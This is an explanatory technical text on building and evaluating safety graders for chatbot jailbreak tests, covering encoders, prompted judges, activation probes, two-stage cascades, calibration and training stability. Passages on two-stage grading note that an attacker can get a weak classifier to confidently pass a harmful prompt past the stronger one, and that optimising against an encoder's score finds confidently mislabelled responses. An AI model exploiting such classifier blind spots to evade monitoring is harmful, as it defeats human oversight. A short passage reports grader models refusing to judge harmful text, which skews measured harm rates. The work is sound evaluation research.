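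For their other task, detecting malicious explanations, the researchers had 1,605 labelled examples, but only 181 were malicious. They considered this too few for fine-tuning, so they prompted large models instead. Llama 3.3 70B did best, with an F1 of 0.747, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 27% of the malicious explanations. A prompted grader needs no training labels, but researchers still need enough labelled examples to discover a failure like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

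### What grading costs

The whole SORRY-Bench evaluation covered about 95,000 responses, or 216 passes. At the measured speeds, BERT would need 14 minutes, the fine-tuned Mistral 40 minutes and GPT-4o almost 16 hours. Xie and colleagues estimate that a pass with GPT-4o takes up to 20 minutes and costs up to $3, so all 216 would take up to three days and cost up to about $650. These times depend on hardware and on the provider's rate limits, and running requests in parallel would shorten them.

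An encoder is sometimes only about three times as fast as a larger model run on the researchers' own hardware, a difference that hardly matters for an evaluation that runs overnight. BERT was a little under three times as fast as the fine-tuned Mistral. Minko and colleagues found almost the same ratio on an A100, where their fastest encoder handled 54 requests a second and YuFeng-XGuard handled 20. Jeon and colleagues measured a far larger gap on older GPUs, where an Ettin encoder processed 244.8 responses a second and Llama Guard 4 processed 1.31.

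The price of large models has also fallen quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 13 each year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the decline at about 47% per quarter since 2023.

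Those estimates come from mathematics, science and games, so the price of safety grading may have fallen at a different rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of price declines for two mathematics benchmarks that range from about 3-fold to 24-fold a year. Researchers save less if they always move to the newest and largest model.

Producing 100,000 verdicts with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost roughly $525, assuming that the criterion, request and response together take 1,500 tokens and the verdict takes 50. This estimate uses the prices Jeon and colleagues list for Sonnet, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the total would be $175. If Sonnet wrote 500 tokens of reasoning and verdict per response, its total would rise to $1,200.

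An encoder could label the same responses for about $2.50 at the speed and hourly machine price ($22.03) that Jeon and colleagues report. But people first have to label its training data. At 26 seconds each, 2,640 labels take 19 hours, which costs about $475 if the raters earn $25 an hour. That is nearly as much as the encoder saves over Sonnet and far more than the cost of Haiku. The researchers have to use the encoder for several evaluations of this size to save money.

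### Repeatability, privacy and refusals

An encoder with fixed weights gives the same response almost the same score every time. Prompted graders are nearly as consistent. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models on 534 examples that one person had labelled. They ran the best 12 models five times with random sampling turned off, and the verdicts agreed at least 95.5% of the time for every model and prompt.

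A bigger risk is that the provider updates or withdraws the model. If researchers grade one chatbot in January and another in June, part of the difference between them may come from a change in the grader. Xie and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer open-weight models, which researchers can download and keep. Encoders have this advantage over commercial services, but so do large open-weight graders.

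Responses may also contain users' personal data or instructions that the researchers don't want to send to another company. Biskupski and Kleber point out that any model running on the researchers' own computers avoids this privacy problem, and some of the open models they tested did nearly as well as GPT-4o. An encoder needs much less hardware than these models. Jeon and colleagues note that Ettin can run on a rented machine without a GPU for $0.25 an hour.

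Some large models also refuse to grade harmful text. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because content filters blocked the inputs, and Llama 3.3 70B occasionally declined to give a verdict. An encoder can't refuse, since its only output is a score. Refusals matter most when they fall mainly on the worst responses, because leaving those out would lower the measured rate of harmful responses.

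Prompted graders are much easier to adapt to a new criterion than fine-tuned classifiers. GPT-4o reached an average F1 of 0.96 across eight tasks, including one on harm to a brand's reputation, with only a change of prompt. The specialised guard models did worse on average than a prompted general model with 7 billion parameters, and ShieldGemma did about as well as guessing. A ready-made guard model is therefore a poor choice for a team with its own criterion. The team can instead fine-tune an encoder on its own labels, but it has to relabel and retrain whenever the criterion changes.

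Jeon and colleagues found that their encoders often missed harmful requests spread over several turns of a conversation, and they recommend encoders as a first filter. Part of this weakness comes from the choice of input, because the encoders received only the final question and response. A large grader given the same input would also lack the earlier turns. Supplying the whole conversation requires an encoder with a long input limit.

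### Classifiers built on a model's own activations

Another cheap option reuses work that a language model has already done. The token vectors inside a model are called its activations, and a linear probe is a very small classifier that turns them into a score. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested probes as a way to detect requests for help with biological weapons. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compute a score for each token t:

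sₜ = σ(w · hₜ)

Here hₜ is the token's activation vector, w is a list of learned weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. One version then takes a running average, in which each new token counts for half, and uses its highest value. This prevents the rest of a long text from averaging out a short dangerous passage.

The probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size and needed almost no extra computation. Retraining only the main model's last layer worked better, slightly outperforming a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size. The exact amounts of computation are confidential, so Cunningham and colleagues give illustrative figures of 0.1% of the main model's computation for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer.

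The tests covered only prompts on one topic, so they don't establish how well probes grade responses. Probes are also hard to use for comparing many chatbots. They require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for commercial models, and each chatbot would need its own probe with its own errors. Researchers could instead run every response through one open-weight model and train a single probe on its activations, but they would lose much of the saving by paying to run the larger model.

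### Two-stage grading

In a two-stage design, a small classifier scores every response, and only the uncertain ones go to a large-model grader or a person. For example, responses scoring below 0.1 might count as safe and those above 0.9 as unsafe, while the rest go to the second stage. This works best if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the responses it scores at 0.9 are unsafe.

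Cunningham and colleagues give the cost as

total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of running the first stage on everything, C₂ is the cost of running the second stage on everything, and f is the share passed on. With 100,000 responses, 10% passed on and the prices above, the options compare as follows.

| Design | Computing cost | Human grading time |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | $2.50 | none |
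| Large-model grader only | $525 | none |
| Encoder, then large-model grader for 10% | $2.50 + 0.1 × $525 = $55 | none |
| People only | none | 710 hours |
| Encoder, then people for 10% | $2.50 | 71 hours |

The table leaves out the 19 hours needed to label the encoder's training data. Adding the encoder to a large-model grader saves $470, about what those labels cost, while adding it to human grading saves more than 600 hours. So the two-stage design is most valuable when people do the second stage or the second grader is very expensive.

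The main weakness of a combination that sends only the encoder's uncertain responses to a larger grader is that it can't correct the encoder's confident errors. Suppose the encoder is wrong about 4,000 of 10,000 uncertain responses and 3,600 of 90,000 confident ones. A perfect grader would correct the 4,000 errors but never receive the other 3,600. If all 3,600 are unsafe responses labelled safe, the reported harmful rate will be 3.6 percentage points too low. Confident errors are likely to be mostly in one direction. For example, an encoder that has learned to associate harm with aggressive wording may give very low harm scores to politely worded scams.

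Minko and colleagues tested a two-stage design on the PolyGuard responses, using one of their small encoders followed by YuFeng-XGuard.

| Confidence the encoder needs to keep a response | Share passed on | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0% | 49.1 |
| 0.95 | 35% | 65.0 |
| 0.99 | 58% | 70.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 100% | 79.2 |

Even when the encoder passed 58% of responses to the large model, F1 was 9 points lower than with the large model alone. All of that loss comes from responses on which the encoder was at least 99% confident. Passing on 10% would have recovered only a small part of the gap in this test. Passing on 58% would raise the computing cost in the earlier example from $55 to $307.

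Cunningham and colleagues had much better results with a probe or a retrained layer as the first stage, reducing computation more than tenfold with little loss of performance. But they were filtering prompts on a single topic, and their formula for computation assumes that nearly all traffic is harmless. In a jailbreak evaluation, every request is harmful and the grader has to determine whether the response helps with it, so a small first stage can handle fewer cases on its own.

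Their design also sent only the prompts that scored above a cut-off to the second stage and treated all others as harmless. The second stage can therefore remove false alarms but can't recover anything the first stage missed. They warn that if an attacker gets the weak model to rate a prompt as safe with high confidence, the prompt will never reach the strong model. Researchers run a similar risk if they optimise attacks against the encoder's score, because the search may find responses that the encoder confidently mislabels.

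The second stage should make different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that two stages sometimes did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors. Asking the same model to check its own work is less promising. When Biskupski and Kleber had six large models review their own verdicts, nearly every combination of model and prompt got worse.

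Researchers can estimate how many confident errors remain by having people label a random sample of the responses that the encoder kept. In the example above, 500 responses drawn from the 90,000 would contain about 20 errors. Labelling all 500 at 26 seconds each would take less than four hours.

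## Fine-tuning an encoder on labelled responses

Fine-tuning turns a set of labelled responses into a classifier, a threshold and an estimate of the classifier's errors. Researchers in 2026 still follow much the same steps Yu and colleagues used in 2023 to train the judgement model for GPTFUZZER, a tool for testing chatbots with jailbreak prompts. They combined 100 harmful questions with 77 prompt templates, sent all 7,700 combinations to ChatGPT and labelled the responses themselves. Then they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to separate jailbroken responses (full or partial compliance) from refusals. hubert233 shared the resulting model as GPTFuzz.

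### Choosing the input

The first decision is whether the classifier receives the request along with the response. Yu and colleagues gave theirs only the response, which could then use all 512 tokens of the input. But the right label can depend on the request. For example, a response that tells the user to gather a skilled team and plan carefully is harmful if the user asked how to commit a crime and harmless if the user asked about staging a play. Yu and colleagues used this example to explain the errors of OpenAI's moderation service, but it applies equally to their own classifier.

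Wang and colleagues compared the two inputs on the Do-Not-Answer data. They trained Longformer on responses from five chatbots and tested it on the sixth, repeating this so that each chatbot was held out once. The table shows how adding the question changed harm detection, in percentage points. Recall and F1 are averages over the harmful and harmless classes.

| Chatbot tested | Harmful responses, of 939 | Change in recall | Change in F1 |
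|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23 | +0.3 | +3.9 |
| ChatGPT | 14 | +10.6 | +2.5 |
| Claude | 16 | −6.3 | −5.2 |
| ChatGLM2 | 85 | +3.5 | +3.0 |
| Llama 2 | 3 | +16.6 | +10.0 |
| Vicuna | 52 | +2.8 | +1.6 |
| Average | 32 | +4.6 | +2.6 |

The largest gain, on Llama 2, comes from one response. Llama 2 had three harmful responses, so detecting one more raises recall on that class by 33 points and the two-class average by about 17. Without Llama 2, the average gain in F1 is only 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues write that the question helped most with sorting responses into their six types, but average F1 rose less on that task (0.5 points) than on harm detection.

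These results are weak evidence for including the request, but they probably understate its value. Every request in Do-Not-Answer is risky, so including it helps the classifier less than it would in a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. A better reason to include the request is that people usually need it to apply the criterion.

A classifier that sees the request as well as the response may rely too much on the request. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, paired 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts with blank responses, all of which should count as safe. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. Llama Guard is a decoder, but an encoder could learn the same shortcut if most harmful requests in its training data came with harmful responses. The training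 data should therefore include many refusals of harmful requests, and researchers can repeat the blank-response test on their own classifier.

### Long responses and conversations

Cutting off the end of a response can remove the harmful part and leave text that looks safe. For example, when a user asked ChatGLM2 for help finding a buyer for stolen goods, it declined, recommended reporting the theft to the police, and then listed places to look for buyers.

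Wang and colleagues compared Longformer, limited to 2,048 tokens, with BERT, which accepts up to 512. The table shows Longformer's advantage, in percentage points, on each response type.

| Response type | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | +1.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Disputes the premise | +2.1 | +2.7 | +2.6 |
| Gives both sides | +5.0 | +12.8 | +9.8 |
| Answers with a disclaimer | −1.9 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
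| Cannot answer or is unsure | +1.3 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Follows the instruction | −1.8 | +11.0 | +2.9 |

Recall rose most for responses that give both sides or follow the instruction. Wang and colleagues say this is because a grader can recognise these types only from the whole response. This is plausible, but Longformer also starts from RoBERTa's weights, which are better than BERT's. The responses averaged only 99 words, so most would have fitted within BERT's input limit. Longformer's higher limit can therefore explain only part of the gain. Running one model at both limits would be a cleaner test.

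Newer encoders accept about 8,000 tokens, so a single response usually fits without truncation. Researchers who use an older encoder should report how many responses they truncated. They can also save space by supplying the plain question instead of the full jailbreak prompt.

A conversation raises a similar problem, because the last exchange may look harmless without the earlier ones. For example, "Yes, the second option would work" could be advice about paint or poison. Jeon and colleagues gave their encoders only the last exchange. The Ettin encoder with 150 million parameters missed 42.2% of the harmful cases across all attacks, and 50.6% when the user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and then asked the chatbot to combine the answers.

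The 400-million-parameter version missed only 11.6% of these conversations, a lower rate than for any other attack type. But it also raised many more false alarms, so its higher recall doesn't show that it was better at recognising harm in them. The test's labels also described the original prompts rather than the responses, so some of the "misses" may have been harmless responses. The test therefore gives only a rough idea of how much harm a last-turn classifier misses.

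### Splitting the data by question

Researchers train the classifier on one part of the labelled data and use another part, the validation set, to make choices such as where to set the threshold. Yu and colleagues split the data by question, with 80 questions (6,160 responses) in the training set and the other 20 (1,540 responses) in the validation set. If they had split the responses at random, each validation response would have had about 61 responses to the same question in the training set. The classifier could then have scored well by learning which questions ChatGPT usually answers.

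Jeon and colleagues split their data by question for the same reason, since each question had answers from up to 16 chatbots. They also stratified the split, which means they kept the share of harmful labels similar in every part.

A split by question still leaves three things in common between training and validation:

- **Templates.** Each of the 77 templates appears 80 times in training and 20 times in validation. If a template makes ChatGPT play a character, the classifier can learn that this style of response usually means compliance.
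- **The chatbot.** ChatGPT wrote every response, so the refusals in both parts share its usual phrases.
- **The labellers.** If the researchers consistently misapplied their own rule, the classifier scores better by copying the mistake.

The validation scores therefore measure how well the classifier performs on ChatGPT's responses to new questions in familiar templates. Wang and colleagues instead held out one chatbot at a time, so their classifier had already trained on other chatbots' answers to every test question.

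Researchers can hold out both questions and templates, but they then have to discard many responses. With Yu and colleagues' data, holding out 20 questions and 15 templates would leave 4,960 responses for training and 300 for validation. Researchers could not use the other 2,440, almost a third, because each shares either a question or a template with the validation set.

### The loss function

During training, the software measures the classifier's errors with a loss function, usually cross-entropy:

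L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of responses and pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of response i. Suppose the classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.83. If people labelled the response unsafe, the loss is −log 0.83 = 0.19. If they labelled it safe, the loss is −log 0.17 = 1.77. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

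When unsafe responses are rare, they contribute little to this average. In Do-Not-Answer, only 193 of the 5,634 responses are harmful. Researchers can compensate with a class-weighted loss:

L = −Σᵢ w(yᵢ) log pᵢ / Σᵢ w(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the correct label of response i and w(yᵢ) is the weight of that class. A common choice is w(c) = N / (2N_c), where N_c is the number of responses in class c. In Do-Not-Answer this gives each harmful response a weight of 14.6 and each harmless one 0.52, so the two classes have equal total weight.

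Weighting also inflates the scores. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by the ratio of the weights, which is about 28 here. A response with a 10% chance of being harmful would then score 0.76. Researchers could get similar labels from an unweighted classifier by lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.034. Weighting matters less for more balanced data, such as Yu and colleagues' validation set, where about 35% of the responses were jailbroken.

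### Training and the GPTFUZZER results

Yu and colleagues trained the encoder on batches of 16 responses. After each batch, the software computed the loss and slightly changed all 355 million parameters to reduce it. The learning rate, which controls the size of these changes, rose to 0.00001 during the first 10% of training and then fell steadily. The gradual rise helps protect the pretrained weights from large early changes. Training ran for 15 passes over the data (epochs) of 385 batches each, for a total of 5,775 updates.

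Other settings can work too. Wang and colleagues trained Longformer for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005. Two training runs can produce somewhat different classifiers even with identical settings.

Researchers usually evaluate the model on the validation set after each epoch to decide when to stop. The epoch with the highest accuracy may not be the one with the lowest loss. Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier whose error rate kept falling after its loss on new data had begun to rise, so it labelled more images correctly while its probabilities became less accurate. Stopping at the lowest validation loss therefore favours accurate probabilities, even if another epoch gives better labels as measured by accuracy or F1.

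Yu and colleagues compared their classifier with four other graders on the 1,540 validation responses. The reported error rates imply that about 545 of them (35.4%) were jailbroken. The fifth column gives the share of responses that each grader would label harmful, given its recall and false positive rate.

| Grader | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Implied harmful rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
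| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 35.1% | 37 seconds |
| GPT-4, prompted | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 38.1% | 87 minutes |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 39.0% | 9 minutes |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | 17.9% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI Moderation | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 6.6% | 4 minutes |

RoBERTa missed about 32 jailbroken responses and wrongly flagged about 27 others, so the two kinds of error almost cancelled out in the harmful rate. GPT-4 missed slightly more (41) and wrongly flagged three times as many (82). Yu and colleagues found that RoBERTa's remaining mistakes were usually on responses that people also find hard to judge.

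RoBERTa had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on 6,160 labels from the same people, for responses to the same templates. GPT-4 received only the written definitions, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt might have improved its score. They also used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and larger models outperformed small encoders in 2026 tests by Minko and colleagues. The result still shows that an encoder can apply one team's criterion very well to responses much like its training data.

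### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on how the researchers will use the labels. To find unsafe responses for people to read, they can choose the highest threshold that still gives, say, 95% recall. To report the rate of harmful responses, they can choose a threshold at which misses and false alarms are about equal in number. Maximising F1 is a common compromise. They should choose the threshold on validation data, because a classifier usually performs better on the responses it was trained on than on new ones.

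A threshold that works on the validation set may fail elsewhere, even if the classifier still ranks responses well. Jeon and colleagues' two Ettin models had nearly the same AUROC, 0.939 for the smaller and 0.929 for the larger. But on test data from other benchmarks, the smaller flagged 111 responses for every 100 that were harmful, and the larger flagged 281. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found a similar mismatch among guard models. Qwen3Guard was best at ranking harmful examples above safe ones, but on two sets of prompts it had a lower F1 than LLaDA-Guard.

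The balance between misses and false alarms also depends on how common unsafe responses are. GPTFUZZER's classifier would label 35.1% of responses unsafe when 35.4% actually are. With the same recall and false positive rate, it would label 7.3% unsafe when 5% actually are, because there would be more safe responses to mislabel and fewer unsafe ones to miss.

### Calibrating the scores

A calibrated classifier is right as often as its confidence implies. Guo and colleagues write this as

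P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p

where ŷ is the predicted label, y the correct one and p̂ the classifier's confidence in its prediction. Two-stage grading relies on this match between confidence and accuracy.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

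where nₘ is the number of predictions in group m. If 60% of predictions have an average confidence of 0.98 but an accuracy of 0.93, and the rest have 0.80 and 0.70, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 7%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues measured calibration in nine guard models. They consider an expected calibration error (ECE) above 10% poor, and the models' average ECE on responses ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several of the models gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%. Guo and colleagues explain that training can produce such overconfidence because a model that already labels nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. Fifteen epochs of training on a few thousand responses could easily have this effect.

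The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the scores for both labels by one number, T, before the softmax:

p(unsafe) = exp(z₁/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T))

Researchers keep the classifier fixed and choose the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5. With logits z₁ = 1.2 and z₂ = −0.4, setting T = 2 lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 0.83 to 0.69. The ranking of responses stays the same, and so does every label at a threshold of 0.5. Any other threshold has to change with the scores to keep the same labels, so it is easier to calibrate before choosing the threshold.

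Temperature scaling works best when the validation data resemble the responses the classifier will grade. On a sentiment-classification test, Guo and colleagues reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.6% to 1.8%. Liu, Huang and colleagues fitted the temperature on one dataset, tested mostly on others, and gained much less. Average ECE on responses fell by at most 3.3 percentage points for eight of their nine guard models and rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for the ninth, MD-Judge.

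Fitting the temperature T on a very small validation set can make overconfidence worse. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the set, the best-fitting T approaches zero, which pushes every probability to 0 or 1. They suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that scaling can't increase confidence.

Temperature scaling also can't undo the effect of class weights, which shift all scores towards "unsafe". In the Do-Not-Answer example, the weights add log 28, or about 3.3, to the difference z₁ − z₂, so researchers can correct the scores by subtracting this amount. They can also use Platt scaling, which fits a multiplier and a shift to the validation data. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change labels at a threshold of 0.5.

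### Keeping a final test set

A validation set can't give an unbiased final score once researchers have used it to choose between versions of a classifier. A team that saves its classifier after each of 15 epochs and tries nine thresholds compares 135 candidates. The best candidate will probably score slightly higher on that set than it would on new data, because its score there is partly luck. Yu and colleagues report their 96.2% accuracy on validation data and describe no separate test set, so the figure may be somewhat high if they also used those data to choose settings.

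The remedy is a third set that is not used for training, model selection, threshold choice or calibration. With 100 questions, a team could use 60 for training (4,620 responses), 20 for validation (1,540) and 20 for the final test (1,540). Responses to the same question tend to resemble each other, so a score from only 20 questions would be less certain than one from 1,540 independent responses.

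Jeon and colleagues took their final test from two benchmarks they had not used in training, and ran it only after choosing their models and thresholds. If researchers retrain a classifier to fix errors they found on a final test, they need a new test set to score it again.

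## How small training sets limit the classifier

Yu and colleagues built their set of 7,700 labelled responses from only 100 questions. Labelling another response to one of these questions usually adds less information than labelling a response to a new question. A large set can also contain few unsafe responses. Researchers should therefore report the numbers of labelled responses, distinct requests and unsafe responses.

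| Labelled data | Responses | Distinct requests | Unsafe responses | Effective sample size if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFUZZER | 7,700 | 100 | about 2,700 | 895 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 5,634 | 939 | 193 | 3,756 |
| SORRY-Bench, training part | 2,640 | 440 | about 800 | 1,760 |

The counts for GPTFUZZER and SORRY-Bench are approximate. They assume that the unsafe share known for part of each set (35% for GPTFUZZER and 30% for SORRY-Bench) applies to the whole set. GPTFUZZER has the most responses but the smallest effective sample size. Do-Not-Answer covers the most requests but has the fewest unsafe examples.

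### Effective sample size

The last column uses a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of responses, m is the number of responses per request, and r is the correlation between the labels of two responses to the same request. The effective sample size falls from n when r is 0 to the number of requests when r is 1, because all responses to a request then have the same label.

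Yu and colleagues had 77 responses to each of 100 questions. With a within-question correlation of r = 0.1, those 7,700 responses are equivalent to 7,700 / (1 + 76 × 0.1), or about 895, independent ones. With r = 0.02 they are equivalent to about 3,060, and with r = 0.3 only 324. Adding more templates to the same 100 questions helps very little, because at r = 0.1 the effective sample size cannot exceed 100 / 0.1 = 1,000.

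The value of 0.1 is an assumption, but researchers can estimate r from their own labels. If 35% of responses are unsafe, both responses in a pair with unrelated labels will be unsafe 12.3% of the time. If both are unsafe in 14.5% of pairs that share a question, r is about 0.1.

Responses that share a template are also correlated. When Yu and colleagues tested the templates on ChatGPT with random sampling turned off, the best template succeeded on 99 of the 100 questions and three templates failed on all of them. If responses that share a template also have a correlation of 0.1, the denominator rises by 99 × 0.1 to 18.5, and the effective sample size falls to 416.

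The formula describes how precisely a sample estimates an average, such as the harmful rate. It is only a rough guide for training, because two responses with the same label can differ in ways that the classifier can learn from.

### How much the random seed matters

With a small training set, chance can also strongly affect the classifier. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, mainly the starting weights of the new final layer and the order of the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) trained the larger BERT model 2,100 times on four language tasks, changing only the seeds.

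| Task | Training examples | Runs | Standard deviation of the score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one text imply another? | 2,500 | 625 | 6.9 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 625 | 6.1 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 8,600 | 625 | 10.1 |
| SST: is a film review positive? | 67,000 | 225 | 0.3 |

The starting weights and the order of examples contributed about equally to the variation. On the three smaller tasks, some runs scored only about as well as always giving the most common label. The best RTE run reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with about 70% in earlier papers using the same model. But that run was the best of 625, measured on only 277 validation examples, so part of the improvement is due to chance.

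Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, traced most failures to a missing step in the software. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps running averages that start at zero, and it normally corrects for this by multiplying the learning rate at update t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

The version of Adam released with BERT left out this correction, and several popular libraries copied it. Without the correction, the tenth update is about 6.5 times too large and the hundredth about 3.2 times too large. Three epochs on 1,000 examples take only 96 updates at a batch size of 32, so the error affects the whole run. On RTE, 48% of the uncorrected runs scored below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing.

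Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow tested whether small training sets cause fine-tuning to fail in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020). They cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and trained with 25 random seeds. Many runs failed when they trained for three epochs. Only one run failed across the three datasets when they trained for as many updates as on the full data, so too few updates explain most of the instability. Even with the longer training, the classifiers scored lower than those trained on all the examples.

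In the failed runs, the gradients (the signals that determine how each weight changes) almost vanished in the lower layers, so those layers hardly learned. Mosbach and colleagues recommend using the corrected Adam, a low learning rate and 20 epochs. On MRPC, these settings raised the average F1 from 84.0 to 90.3 and cut the standard deviation from 3.9 to 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues found that longer training helped too, as did resetting the top few layers to random values before fine-tuning. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over 20 seeds, with 1,000 training examples and the corrected Adam.

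| Task | Three epochs | Longer training | Top layers reset, three epochs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 89.7 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 0.5 | 90.8 ± 0.4 | 91.2 ± 0.5 |
| MRPC | 80.5 ± 3.3 | 83.8 ± 2.1 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 86.0 ± 1.2 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 78.6 ± 2.0 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 81.9 ± 0.5 | 82.1 ± 0.3 |
| MNLI | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |

Training for longer is the easier way to prevent failed runs and gives most of the benefit. Yu and colleagues already trained for 15 epochs. For SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues used the smaller BERT, which is much less prone to failed runs.

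Even successful runs can classify individual responses differently. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained RoBERTa-large with five random seeds on 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to 5% of the questions on average. Scores tended to vary less on tasks with larger training sets, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

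Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, found more disagreement on toxicity. They trained a RoBERTa model 40 times and kept the 35 versions with an error rate close to that of a published classifier. On average, two of these versions disagreed on 8.3% of texts, and the 35 together gave conflicting labels to 34% of texts. Some of these were texts on which all the human raters agreed.

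Two classifiers that disagree on 8.3% of responses can still produce the same harmful rate if their disagreements cancel out. If one classifier labels every disputed response harmful, the rates will differ by 8.3 percentage points. Researchers should train with several seeds and report the range of harmful rates. They can also average the scores from all successful runs, which makes the labels depend less on any one seed. Zhang and colleagues recommend five or ten runs for choosing a single model.

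### How many labels are enough

A learning curve plots a classifier's score against the number of training labels. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) gives such curves for RoBERTa-large on four tasks, with 50 to 1,000 labels. Scores rose quickly up to a point between 200 and 500 labels, then began to level off. But each test set had only 200 examples, so an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 2 points. Small gains beyond 500 labels could easily be too small to see in these curves.

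The number of labelled examples an encoder needs to beat a prompted model varies much more. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) trained BERT and RoBERTa 100 times at each training size. They compared the better encoder with the best of several prompted models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. The table gives the results for tasks with two classes, as in most safety grading. The stricter count is the number of examples the encoder needs to win even when its score is one standard deviation below average and the prompted model's is one above.

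| Task | Labels to beat a prompted model on average | Labels to beat it reliably | Labels to beat a model given examples in its prompt, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 350 | 900 | 9,000 |
| MRPC | 350 | 500 | 375 |
| CoLA | 350 | 700 | 500 |
| BoolQ | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 |

Safety grading probably resembles BoolQ most, because both require judging a passage in light of a question. If so, a few thousand labels may not be enough to beat even these prompted models, and current large models are much stronger. For tasks with four or more classes, such as sorting news by topic, 30 to 40 training labels were enough to beat prompting without examples.

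Encoders can do very well on simpler safety labels when data are plentiful. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025), BERT detected violence and hate with 95.5% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model given a few examples. However, a fine-tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters reached 99%.

The most recent comparison, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026), gave each method 500 training labels plus a validation set. The baseline was a simple prompt to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question. For 13 classification tasks, the study measured how far each method closed the gap between this baseline and the method in the task's original paper. The original methods usually had more labels.

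Fine-tuned encoders closed a median of 59% of the gap. Calibrating Jev and using the labels to search for better questions closed 72%, at a median cost of $1.66 per search. But the two methods performed about equally well on 12 of the tasks pooled together. On the remaining task, encoder training was unstable, and scores had a standard deviation of 9.5 points across seeds. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model, closed 97%. A team with 500 labels and a suitable GPU would therefore usually get better labels from a large fine-tuned model than from an encoder.

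A simple prompt is enough for some criteria but not for others. Without any training labels, Jev scored 87.0% at judging refusals on the XSTest benchmark, compared with 80.4% for the original paper's grader. On LifeTox, which concerns unsafe advice, Jev scored 78.4, while the original trained classifier scored 96.5. Jev most often fell short when annotators had followed a convention that wasn't stated in the label's name.

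Large models can learn safety criteria from very few labels. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) used prompt-tuning, which trains a short list of vectors placed before the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model could match the best published results on safety datasets after prompt-tuning on as few as 80 labelled examples.

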